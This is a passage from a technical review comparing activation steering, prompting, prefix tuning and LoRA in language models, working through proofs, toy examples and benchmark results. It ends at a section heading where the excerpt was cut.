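A whole layer is harder to match than one head, because the same shift r has to work for every head. Zhu and Zhu construct a layer with two heads in which each head can be matched by its own shift, but no single shift matches both. Both prompted outputs are about −0.42. To match them, the steered activation would need two equal coordinates, but then neither output can go below −1/e, or about −0.37.

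The output matrix W_O can sometimes make the match possible by cancelling the errors of different heads. In this example, a shared shift exists if W_O adds the two outputs. In general, r has only as many numbers as the attention output it must reproduce, and the equations are nonlinear, so a solution is not guaranteed.

Zhu and Zhu suggest looking for a separate shift at each layer, but don't prove that a full set of matching shifts exists. Dherin and colleagues could extend their result through the model because they computed new patches for every token, but a shift to one context token has to work for all later tokens that attend to it.

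An engineer can avoid some of these difficulties by editing keys and values directly. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the stored entries of chosen tokens once, before generation continues. Because the cache holds keys and values separately, the edit doesn't have to meet the null-space condition, and heads with their own cached entries don't have to share one shift.

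Changing keys is risky in practice, however. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) used differences between cached entries as steering vectors, and coherence fell to 27% when the edit included the keys. Positional encoding rotates keys but not values, and editing only the values worked, though the effect was about half as strong as putting the text in the prompt.

### Testing the match in a real model

Zhu and Zhu checked the geometry on 100 examples with the openly released model OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes the normalisation and positional encoding missing from the proofs. Using a four-token prompt, they steered one input token and three generated tokens, and fitted a vector that approximately matched the prompted attention output for one query. They then moved the query away from its original value.

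The error was very small for queries in the matching set and grew with distance from it. In separate tests, the set had fewer dimensions when there were more prompt or steered tokens, and the error tended to be higher. These results support the predicted pattern, but they don't show that the formula for r is accurate in a real model, because the team fitted the vector.

Zhu and Zhu also compared shifts constructed in this way with ordinary steering vectors for safety, which they computed as the difference between average activations over 100 harmless and 100 harmful texts. The constructed shift was solved jointly across all heads to match the prompted attention output at the first generated token. In their main text they call the two "highly correlated", but in their appendix they report only positive cosine similarities and a partial alignment, which is the safer reading. The constructed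 shift depends on the particular prompt and input, so a vector averaged over many texts could hardly match it exactly.

### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu also asked whether steering, like a prompt, could act early and still influence the whole answer. Their method, Prefix Steering, applies an existing steering vector to the last prompt token, and sometimes to the next few tokens, then stops.

They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three tasks required, respectively, safe responses to harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two required the model to solve a mathematics problem and give its final answer inside a box command in one task and in plain text in the other. A language model judged whether each response showed the target behaviour. They measured general ability by accuracy on multiple-choice questions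 for the first three tasks and on the mathematics problems for the formatting tasks.

The comparison covered the unmodified model, a short system prompt, and steering for one token, for five tokens and throughout generation. The team chose each layer and strength on 50 separate examples, aiming to get the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unmodified model's ability score. They repeated the comparison with a second kind of steering, which sets the angle between the activation and the steering direction without changing the activation's length.

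Steering for one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's control, and it reduced accuracy less. Five tokens generally gave more control than one, but with some loss of ability. Full steering gave the strongest control in some settings. On OLMo 3 7B, short steering also compared well with methods that reduce or adapt the steering strength during generation.

The comparison with prompting depended on the task:

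- Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers.
- Steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers.

Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models may tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so a request for plain text has to overcome that tendency. The prompts were instructions of only a sentence or two, such as to respond with clearly positive sentiment. More careful prompts might have done better on the tasks where steering outperformed prompting.

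The choice of strengths may also have favoured short steering. The team tried ordinary steering vectors at only four strengths: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical size of an activation. Full steering adds its vector at every token, so its best strength could easily lie between two of these values.

A shorter intervention can partly compensate by being stronger. Adding λr at several positions has roughly the same effect on a head as adding βr at one of them if

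β = λ × (total attention weight of all the steered positions) / (weight of the one position)

If two positions have a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the position with a quarter requires four times the strength needed to steer both. The match is exact when r has no effect on the attention scores. In a test that replaced steering at 128 positions with steering at one, the strength given by this formula had the lowest average error of those tried. Zhu and Zhu don't use the formula to choose strengths for the behavioural tests, because closely matching full steering might also reproduce its damage to the model's abilities.

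Other work also favours brief interventions. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to act on only a few prompt tokens, learning each vector's strength along with its direction. These vectors outperformed steering over the full sequence on AxBench, which tests how well a method brings chosen concepts into a model's answers. An accompanying article, *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, proposes that fewer interventions leave more of the model's knowledge and reasoning intact. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains steering to imitate prompts, finds that prompts affect some tokens much more strongly than others.

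None of these behavioural results tests the matching theorem directly. Prefix Steering uses averaged vectors, not the shifts that the proof constructs, and its effect may last for a different reason. In one example, steering the last token of a harmful request led the model to begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. The later tokens may have attended to the altered activation, as they would to a prompt, or they may have followed from the word "Sorry".

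The formatting tasks show that the effect can persist after a long stretch of reasoning, but the reasoning text might sustain it, rather than the changed keys and values. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Restoring the original keys and values after the first few generated tokens would help to do so, because any remaining effect would then come from the text.

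## Proofs that a small weight change acts like a shift in activations

Fine-tuning alters a model's weight matrices, which slightly changes every activation computed from them. Adila and colleagues work out which activation shifts would reproduce those changes and where in the block to add them.

### Expanding a gated MLP

In the gated MLP, let a_g = W_g h be the gate vector and a_u = W_u h the up vector. Their product is m = φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u, and the output is y = W_d m. Shifting the input from h to h + Δh moves the gate vector by W_gΔh and the up vector by W_uΔh. To first order, the output moves by

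Δy ≈ W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_gΔh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_uΔh)]

Here φ′ is the derivative of φ. Training leaves h alone and changes the three matrices by ΔW_g, ΔW_u and ΔW_d, which moves the output by

Δy ≈ W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

The two brackets have the same form, so an input shift Δh has the same effect as the changes to W_g and W_u if W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h. *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, an earlier blog post by Adila and Cooper, states this condition. It is hard to meet because the same shift has to satisfy the equations for both the gate path and the up path. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that means 28,672 equations in 4,096 unknowns.

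The condition is stricter than necessary, though, since only the final output has to match. Take an MLP of width 1 with W_g = 1, W_u = 3, W_d = 1 and φ = ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For positive h, its output is h × 3h = 3h². Suppose training raises W_g to 1.05 and leaves W_u unchanged. Matching the gate path requires a shift of 0.05h and matching the up path requires no shift, so no single shift matches both. But a shift of 0.025h gets the output almost right. At h = 2, the original MLP with this shift outputs 12.6075, and the trained MLP outputs 12.6. The shift has to grow with h, so a fixed steering vector would be right at only one positive value of h.

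The term ΔW_d m has no counterpart in the formula for an input shift. Adila and Cooper point out that everything an input shift does must pass through W_d, so it cannot produce an output outside the space that W_d's columns span. In a Llama-style model this barrier is probably weak, because W_d has 14,336 columns of only 4,096 numbers each, and they would normally span the whole output space. The effect of an input shift then depends on the square matrix

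A(h) = W_d[diag(φ(a_g))W_u + diag(φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u)W_g]

If A(h) is invertible, every desired change at that token, including ΔW_d m, has a Δh that matches it to first order. But the required shift may be too large for the expansion to hold, and it will differ from token to token. The hard part is finding a simple rule that gives a suitable shift at every token.

Adding the shift after the MLP avoids the problem. The shift no longer passes through W_d or the nonlinearity, so it can supply ΔW_d m directly.

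### The oracle shift

If the added vector may depend on the input in any way at all, equivalence is nearly true by definition. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

δh_oracle = h_fine-tuned − h_base

Adding this difference to the base activation gives the fine-tuned activation. Adila and colleagues call the difference the oracle and use it as a theoretical target, since computing it requires the fine-tuned model. The same subtraction would work for a weight change of any size, even one that replaced the weights with random numbers, so the claim is meaningful only to the extent that a simple function can replace the oracle.

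Even a tiny weight change usually shifts activations differently for different inputs, so a fixed vector is too simple to describe its effect. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, multiply a LoRA update by a strength s and differentiate a layer's activation with respect to s. For an input x, the resulting shift is approximately sJ(x), where J(x) is the derivative at s = 0. The error shrinks with s², and they bound it using the second derivatives. They average J(x) over many inputs to get a single steering vector.

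Replacing J(x) with its average J̄ adds an error of s(J(x) − J̄). This error and the effect are both proportional to s, so making the update smaller doesn't reduce the relative error. To first order, a small weight change is therefore equivalent to a shift that depends on the input, and it is equivalent to a fixed vector only if J(x) is the same for every input.

The next simplest candidate for the shift is a linear function of the activation. Adila and Cooper found that the oracle shifts from a fine-tuned model lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but shifts can do this without being linear in the activation. For example, if the shift is always (|x|, 0), every shift lies on one line, yet no matrix turns x into |x|. When Adila and Cooper replaced the oracle with its best linear fit, the model's output probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, or slightly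 further.

They then trained adapters directly on each task instead of fitting the oracle. The accuracy results below are therefore for adapters that perform the tasks about as well as a fine-tuned model but don't necessarily reproduce its activations.

Adila and colleagues also bound how much an error in one layer can grow in the next. For an MLP with a sigmoid gate and its skip connection, the bound depends on the model's width, the norms of the matrices and the spread of the activations. With a width of 4,096 and the other quantities set to 1 for illustration, an error can grow 18-fold in a single MLP, which compounds to a factor of roughly 10⁴⁰ over 32 layers. Real errors probably grow far less, but a worst-case bound this loose can't give developers a useful guarantee about a deep model.

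### Steering after the whole block

Adila and colleagues recommend placing the adapter at the end of the block, after the skip connection. For a freely chosen shift, this position is no better than the one just after the MLP, because the order of the additions doesn't matter. But an adapter at the end of the block takes as input the sum of the MLP's output, the attention output and the incoming stream, while one just after the MLP takes only the MLP's output.

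Adila and Cooper illustrate the difference with an extreme case, W_d = 0. The MLP then outputs zero at every token, so an adapter that reads only this output can add only a constant. An adapter placed after the block can still respond to the rest of the residual stream.

The empirical argument for this position is weaker. In a Llama model answering Winogrande questions, the MLP's output was 40 to 70% as large as the block's output, depending on the layer. Adila and colleagues interpret this as an upper limit on how much of fine-tuning's effect an adapter after the MLP can reproduce. But the relative size of two activations is little evidence of how fine-tuning changes them. A shift added after the MLP also enters the residual stream, where it can compensate for a change in attention.

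Reading the sum has a cost too, because the adapter cannot always tell the parts apart. If the MLP's outputs and the rest of the stream lie in subspaces that share only the zero vector, a projection can separate them. A linear adapter after the block can then copy any linear adapter after the MLP exactly. In real models the subspaces usually overlap, and Adila and colleagues prove that the best copy has a relative squared error of

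Σᵢ (σᵢ² / Σⱼσⱼ²) sin²θᵢ

The σᵢ are the singular values of the matrix of desired shifts, which measure how much the shifts vary along each of their main patterns across the examples. The θᵢ are the angles between those patterns and the patterns in the block's output. The error is small when the same examples are close together in both the desired shifts and the block's outputs.

### A function that needs both kinds of change

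Linear steering differs from a change to W_d because of the same difficulty with sums. For example, a one-dimensional block that computes x + ReLU(x) has slope 2 for positive x and 1 for negative x. The target has slope 1 for positive x and 3 for negative x.

| Change | Function | Slope for x > 0 | Slope for x < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + ReLU(x) | 2 | 1 |
| Rescale the output | s(x + ReLU(x)) | 2s | s |
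| Reweight the ReLU | x + c ReLU(x) | 1 + c | 1 |
| Both, with s = 3 and c = −2/3 | 3x − 2 ReLU(x) | 1 | 3 |

Combining a linear adapter after the block with a change to the MLP's last matrix reaches the target, but neither is enough alone. The adapter can only rescale the output, so the positive slope stays twice the negative one. Changing the matrix can only reweight the ReLU, so the negative slope stays at 1.

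Adila and colleagues prove the general version for an MLP with fixed features F(x). With both changes available, the block can compute A(x + WF(x)) for any matrices A and W. Choosing A = P and W = P⁻¹Q gives Px + QF(x) whenever P is invertible. Their printed proof mistakenly inverts P − I instead of P, where I is the identity matrix. This would give 3x − 3 ReLU(x) in the example, but the general result still holds.

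The separation depends on fixed features and a linear adapter. If the MLP also had a unit computing ReLU(−x), reweighting would be enough, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A nonlinear adapter could reach the target on its own by halving positive outputs and tripling negative ones. So the proof does not show that steering can do anything that full fine-tuning of a real model cannot.

It did lead Adila and colleagues to try joint adaptation, which trains a LoRA update and an activation adapter together. At first this brought little benefit, because early in training both parts learned nearly the same output directions. They then forced the adapter's outputs to be orthogonal to the LoRA update's. This constraint would rule out the solution in the table, where both changes act along the same line, so the experiments do not test the advantage identified in the proof.

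With the constraint, joint adaptation beat both of its components in six of nine combinations of model and task. Adila and colleagues report a maximum gain of 3.8 points on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, where joint adaptation scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. The adapter alone scored 86.2%, so the gain over the better component was 2.3 points. A rank-16 LoRA update, with slightly more parameters than the joint method, scored 88.4%.

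### Accuracy compared with full fine-tuning

The main experiments covered four models and six benchmarks. BoolQ, Winogrande and ARC-Challenge test reading, common sense and science. GSM8K and AQuA contain mathematics problems, and ListOps contains long nested expressions to evaluate. Adila and colleagues trained linear rank-8 adapters at the end of every block. The adapters had 0.04% as many parameters as the model, or 0.02% for the largest model.

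The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning across the six benchmarks, in percentage points, calculated from the three smaller models' accuracies.

| Model | LoRA, rank 8 | ReFT, rank 8 | Post-block adapter, rank 8 | One vector per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.1 | −6.6 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

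On Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on BoolQ, Winogrande and ListOps, but trailed it by 0.6 on GSM8K. Adila and colleagues give the average gap as 0.2 to 0.9 points, and as 0.4 to 1.5 in the abstract of the ICML conference version.

A gap this small is impressive for so few parameters, but some of the comparisons are weak evidence. Winogrande questions have two options, and full fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B scored only 51.4%, so any method could roughly match it by guessing. The full fine-tuning scores also come from a single run, whereas the others are averages over five.

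The claim that the adapters consistently outperform LoRA doesn't hold for Qwen 3 4B, where LoRA was better on average. On Gemma, LoRA trailed only because of ListOps, where its score had a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs. LoRA beat the adapters on four of the other five benchmarks.

On Llama 3.1 8B, single vectors averaged only 1.4 points below full fine-tuning, and they scored slightly above it on BoolQ and Winogrande. But on Qwen 3 4B they reached only 65.3% on ListOps, against 77.1% for full fine-tuning. A rank-1 adapter scored 63.6%, even though its shift can vary with the input, while the rank-8 adapter scored 74.0%. This suggests that Qwen needed shifts in several directions for this task. The task alone doesn't explain the shortfall, because a single vector per block came within 1.6 points of full fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B.

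Adila and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions on about 52,000 examples. They measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length.

| Method | Trained parameters | Win rate ± standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.49% ± 0.51 |
| Post-block adapter, nonlinear, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.34% ± 0.48 |
| Post-block adapter, linear, rank 16 | 0.05% | 11.00% ± 0.53 |
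| ReFT, rank 16, every layer | 0.05% | 10.96% ± 0.43 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26% | 10.52% ± 0.48 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.52% | 9.59% ± 0.40 |
| ReFT, rank 4, four layers | 0.004% | 9.50% ± 0.49 |

The top five methods are within about one point of each other, too close to rank with confidence. ReFT with the same number of parameters nearly matched the linear adapter, so the position after the block made little difference here.

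The remaining test used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it examples to imitate. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started at 10.2% on GSM8K and reached 81.5% with LoRA, 84.3% with a linear adapter and 84.7% with a nonlinear one. The adapters had about a thirteenth as many parameters as the LoRA update. The model had already been trained to reason, so its low starting score probably reflects the answer format or a length limit as well as ability.

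Nonlinear adapters also did about as well as linear ones on Winogrande in Qwen 3 models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. Adila and colleagues take this as support for their first-order analysis, but that analysis requires the shift to be small. A linear adapter computes its shift as a linear function of h, and that shift can still be large.

Besides the restriction to small changes, the paper acknowledges that its experiments didn't fully separate the effect of changing the adapter's position from the effect of applying it at every layer. The experiments mostly measured accuracy and parameter counts, so they don't show whether the adapters match fine-tuning in their side effects or when the type of input changes.

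A first-order argument describes ordinary fine-tuning less accurately the further training moves the model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Its method adds a penalty during training to keep the model close to its starting point.

### Preference and utility as the change grows

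Turning up a change gradually is one way to see where first-order behaviour ends. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, do this for three kinds of intervention, which they write as changes to one linear layer:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Local fine-tuning, which trains only selected weights, can use both ΔW and Δb, while LoRA uses only ΔW and a steering vector uses only Δb. Xu and colleagues call all three "dynamic weight updates", but the shared formula does not make them equivalent. The formula is useful in practice because its multipliers let an experimenter strengthen, weaken or reverse a change after training it.

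To measure the effects, Xu and colleagues pair each question with two answers, one showing the target trait and one showing its opposite. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of their combined probability, and is meant to capture whether the model still gives a coherent and relevant answer.

Suppose a model gives a particular positive restaurant review a probability of 0.03 and a negative one 0.01, and steering changes these to 0.009 and 0.001. Preference rises because the odds in favour of the positive review go from 3:1 to 9:1, but utility falls because the combined probability drops from 0.04 to 0.01.

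This split is always possible, because any two probabilities have a total and a ratio, but treating the total as a measure of competence is a further assumption. A steered model that wrote equally good reviews in different words would give less probability to the two reference answers, and so would appear to have lost utility.

Xu and colleagues trained each kind of intervention at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks covered psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. When the multiplier m was small, preference changed roughly in proportion to it, as a first-order analysis would predict. At larger multipliers, the curve bent and levelled off. Utility was usually highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction.

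Their explanation is that a model's normal activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and the later layers handle activations far from it badly. They represent this with a validity factor D(m), which is highest where the steered activation meets the surface:

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α measures how well the change aligns with the preferred trait, β and β′ set the starting levels, and b and b′ are offsets. The values of m₀, L and p set where validity peaks and how fast it falls, and they can differ for positive and negative m. If α = p = 1, L = 100 and the other constants in the preference formula are zero, preference rises from about 1 at m = 1 to 5 at m = 10, then falls to 3 at m = 30. A constant α fits a steering vector more naturally than a weight update, because the shift a weight update causes in activations varies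 in direction and size with the input.

The curves fit the data closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and a negative value means the curve predicts worse than always guessing the average. But the preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit to one smooth curve is weak evidence for the mechanism. A better test is whether a curve fitted to the training questions predicts results on new ones. The ranges below cover both models and each training method, averaged over the three datasets.

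| Intervention | Preference R², training questions | Preference R², new questions | Utility R², new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | 0.98 to 0.99 | −3.79 to 0.27 | −1.14 to 0.89 |
| LoRA | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Steering vector | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.99 |

The utility curves mostly carried over for LoRA and steering vectors, but the preference curves were less reliable, and those for local fine-tuning often failed completely. The worst failures were on AxBench, which had only eight test questions per concept. Xu and colleagues suggest that input-dependent changes are more sensitive to which questions are in the test. This is consistent with the algebra, since a steering vector adds the same shift for every question, while the shift from a weight change depends on the input. Xu and colleagues do not directly measure the distance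 to the proposed surface, so other causes of declining utility could produce similar curves.

Xu and colleagues also used the analysis to design a training objective called SPLIT, which rewards a preference for the target answer while keeping both answers probable. On AxBench with Gemma, a judge's combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency was 1.62 out of 2 for local fine-tuning, 1.64 for LoRA and 1.65 for a steering vector. With Qwen, the scores were 1.43, 1.64 and 1.65, in the same order. For these traits, a single vector was at least as effective as the weight updates. They left multi-turn reasoning and safety-critical content largely untested.

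## Proofs of what prompts, vectors and low-rank updates cannot do

Two methods can score similarly on a set of tests even though one can do things the other cannot. Researchers have proved limits on what prompts, prefixes and LoRA can do. Some of these limits hold for any model, whereas many of the proofs that prompting can do almost anything rely on a model that the researchers designed for the purpose.

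### Prefixes and the direction of attention

The formula for an added token shows that a prefix leaves the relative attention weights of the original tokens unchanged. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) argue from this that prefix tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. A prefix can only mix its own fixed values into a head's output, whereas fine-tuning can change W_Q and W_K, and so which tokens attend to which.

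Petrov and colleagues tested what this means in practice on small transformers that they trained on sequences of numbers.

| Model | Pretraining | New task | Accuracy with a prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| 1 layer, 4 heads | Sort up, sort down, add one or add two, at random | Always do one of the four | 90 to 98% |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | The same four tasks | Sort up, then add one | 93% |
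| 40 layers, 4 heads | The same four tasks | Replace each number with its count | 1% |

Full fine-tuning reached 85% on descending order. The pretrained model attends to the smallest numbers first, and a prefix cannot make it start with the largest. Sorting and then adding one combines two skills from pretraining, whereas counting needs a skill that none of the four tasks teaches. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine existing skills but cannot teach a completely new one. The counting result goes beyond their proof, which covers a single layer, but it comes from only one task and three training runs.

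In a deeper model, a prefix can redirect attention indirectly. Suppose one layer outputs 0 at the current token, 1 at token A and 0 at token B, and the next layer's attention score is the product of two tokens' outputs. Both scores are 0, so A and B get equal attention. A prefix that takes half of the attention in the earlier layer and has a value of 4 changes the three outputs to 2, 2.5 and 2, and the scores to 5 and 4. A then gets about 2.7 times as much attention as B.

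Petrov and colleagues derive this effect themselves and show that it is still more limited than fine-tuning. The prefix adds to the score terms that each depend on a single token, while fine-tuning can change how each pair of tokens interacts.

A steering vector has a similar limit. Suppose an engineer adds r to every token just before an attention layer that has no normalisation. The score between query i and token j becomes

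(qᵢ + W_Q r)·(kⱼ + W_K r) = qᵢ·kⱼ + (W_Q r)·kⱼ + terms that are the same for every j

The vector r can redirect attention, but it changes a given token's attention score by the same amount for every query. If one query attends more to token A than to token B, and another attends more to B than to A, no choice of r can reverse both orderings. Fine-tuning can reverse both by flipping the sign of W_Q.

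### Why prefixes do badly on large models

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that fixed attention patterns explain prefix tuning's poor results on modern language models. They trained prefixes for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 3B and looked at the final layer's attention weights. After removing the prefix tokens and rescaling the other weights to sum to one, they found that the pattern had changed significantly.

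This evidence is heat maps for one example from each of two datasets. The paper also compares the Qwen model's representations at layer 18 before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.998 with LoRA, 0.880 with a 16-vector prefix and 0.796 with a 64-vector prefix. The paper treats this similarity as a close approximation of the change in attention, although it measures what the layer outputs and not where it attends.

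The measurements are compatible with the proof. In the first layer, removing the prefix and rescaling the remaining attention weights would recover the original pattern exactly. By the final layer, prefixes in earlier layers have changed the activations from which the model computes its queries and keys, so the pattern can differ. However, the measurements suggest that the proof alone cannot explain why prefixes fail in deep models.

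Wang, Chen and colleagues instead blame a trade-off that arises because the prefix and the input share the same attention. A relatively long prefix leaves too little attention for the input, and a relatively short one has little influence. To avoid this trade-off, they replaced the prefix with a separate term, φ(q)ᵀM, added to the attention output, where φ is a fixed function and M a trained matrix. This beat prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points across six settings with few training examples. But M also gives the method more freedom than a prefix has, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing the trade-off.

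### Two examples that no soft prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that lengthening a soft prompt, which adds trained numbers, does not always let a single-layer transformer fit a small dataset. The paper constructs two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit exactly.

Both inputs end in the same token, so that token has the same query in both. Attention to the prompt alone therefore gives the same vector p in both examples. Let aᵢ be the attention output for example i without a prompt, and cᵢ the attention output that would lead to the correct answer. If the prompt takes a share λᵢ of the attention, it has to satisfy

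(1 − λᵢ)aᵢ + λᵢp = cᵢ, or p = (cᵢ − (1 − λᵢ)aᵢ) / λᵢ

Suppose that

a₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0), c₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0)

a₂ = (0, 0, 0, 1), c₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0)

Example 1 requires p to have a positive first entry and a zero second entry, and example 2 requires the opposite. A longer prompt does not help, because it still produces a single p for both examples.

The theorem assumes that the attention matrices have full rank, that the MLP can produce the required answers, and that the two inputs give different vectors after attention. The construction also needs enough dimensions. Four suffice if the MLP's two matrices are small enough to make the MLP with its skip connection invertible.

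Under the same assumptions, fine-tuning the MLP can fit both examples, because the MLP receives a different vector for each and can learn to map it to the corresponding answer. In experiments with 10-dimensional tokens, the error from prompt tuning stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length. Fine-tuning the MLP brought the error almost to zero, and so did a rank-2 LoRA update.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also compare how many parameters each method needs. For any single-layer model of width d, there is a dataset of n examples, with n less than d, that takes at least n prompt vectors to fit, or nd parameters. LoRA can fit n examples with a number of parameters proportional to nd, if the MLP has at least n hidden units. These results don't prove that LoRA needs fewer parameters, since both counts grow in proportion to nd.

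The paper's result for deeper models is weaker. If any change to the input of the attention or the MLP in every layer produces a smaller change in its output, the whole network is invertible, and prompting cannot teach it a task that requires two different inputs to produce the same output. But the bound used to check this condition for attention grows with the square of the input's size, so the check can fail when prompt vectors are large. In the paper's experiment with LLaMA 7B, the size of the soft prompt kept growing during tuning until the training loss levelled off.

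### Universal prompting with a specially built model

The same paper proves that prompting can be universal. For any error tolerance, there is a single transformer that can approximate every function in a broad class, using a different soft prompt for each. The class contains all sequence-to-sequence functions, on a bounded range, whose outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs.

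Wang, Chauhan and colleagues build this transformer by first rounding all inputs and outputs to a finite grid. Only finitely many functions exist on the grid, so each can have its own prompt. They then construct a network that uses the prompt to identify the function and returns that function's value for the input, much as an interpreter runs a program.

Petrov and colleagues give a smaller example. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign one output token to each input token. A single hard token can select at most V of these assignments, but Petrov and colleagues build a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of them. If V is 3, the soft vector can select any of 27 assignments, and the hard token at most 3. The vector stores the output for every input, and the transformer looks up the relevant one.

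These results are consistent with the two-example theorem. Universality proofs use a transformer chosen to have a prompt for every function, whereas in the two-example proof the transformer is given and the dataset is chosen so that no prompt can make the transformer fit it. A developer with a pretrained model is in the second situation, because training has already fixed the weights.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, later asked whether prompting can change a pretrained model's behaviour arbitrarily. The word "pretrained" in the title could mislead, since Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, list the paper among those that design specific transformers to be universal. They say the same of a proof that prompts can make a transformer carry out any computation.

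In real models, soft prompts can elicit more completions than token prompts, though how many more is unclear. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, they got 24,426 different completions. By varying one soft vector instead, they found at least 46,812 different ten-token completions.

### How hard it is to find a good prompt

Yu and colleagues study ordinary text prompts for a transformer with fixed weights. They define a task as a finite set of queries and answers, and the same prompt must be used for every query. A prompt succeeds if the average loss is at most a threshold α, where the loss on an answer is minus the log of its probability. The prompt can have at most cℓ^d tokens, where ℓ is the length of the longest answer and c and d are constants.

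They prove that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed prompt quickly, but an efficient method for deciding whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution. The proof converts a logical formula into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. The problem remains NP-complete for a single query and answer, and for a model that always outputs its most probable token.

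This is a worst-case result about transformers built from formulas, so it does not show that good prompts are hard to find for any particular language model. But developers who want to bound a model's behaviour by searching over prompts cannot expect an efficient method that works for every model.

Yu and colleagues also prove that no fixed transformer can be prompted into every task. For some sets of queries and some α, every transformer has answers that no prompt of the permitted length can make it give. The proof uses two queries for which the model's outputs become more alike as the prompt gets longer. The result requires that there be no limit on the length of the answers. If their length is bounded and the transformer's designer knows the queries in advance, prompts can be enough for any set of answers.

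### Very short and very long prompts

Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero if the prompt grows more slowly than the answer, because the prompt's share of attention falls as the answer gets longer. Some twenty-token answers also have no ten-token prompt that makes them likely, because there are far fewer ten-token prompts than twenty-token answers.

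However, a small change in average loss can hide a large practical effect. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of an answer's first token from one in a million to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The whole answer becomes 900,000 times more likely, but if it has 10,000 tokens, its average loss per token falls by only about 0.0014. A short prompt can determine which long answer a model gives and still "add little" in the theorem's sense.

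Very long prompts have the opposite problem, which Yu and colleagues call the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". If two queries have the same length and end in the same token, a sufficiently long prompt that makes an answer longer than either query likely for one makes it almost as likely for the other. When N such queries need N different answers, the average loss is at least about ln N, the loss from giving each correct answer a probability of 1/N.

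This resembles the trade-off that Wang, Chen and colleagues describe for prefixes. The length that counts as sufficiently long depends on the transformer, and the theorem gives no figure for any real model. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's, but they prove only that some transformers avoid both problems at such lengths. Their transformers use relative position encoding and have no normalisation layers.

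They also ask whether a prompt that works on N examples will work on new ones from the same source. Let T be the size of the vocabulary. With probability at least 1 − δ, the success rates on old and new examples differ by no more than

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √N

for every prompt of up to L tokens. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and success means a loss of at most α on an example. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. Yu and colleagues prove that this can't be improved in general, by constructing a transformer and a distribution for which prompts much longer than this fit the examples and fail elsewhere.

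The guarantee is very conservative. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and a ten-token prompt, it requires about 94,000 examples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the two success rates are within 10 percentage points of each other.

### Prompting as evidence

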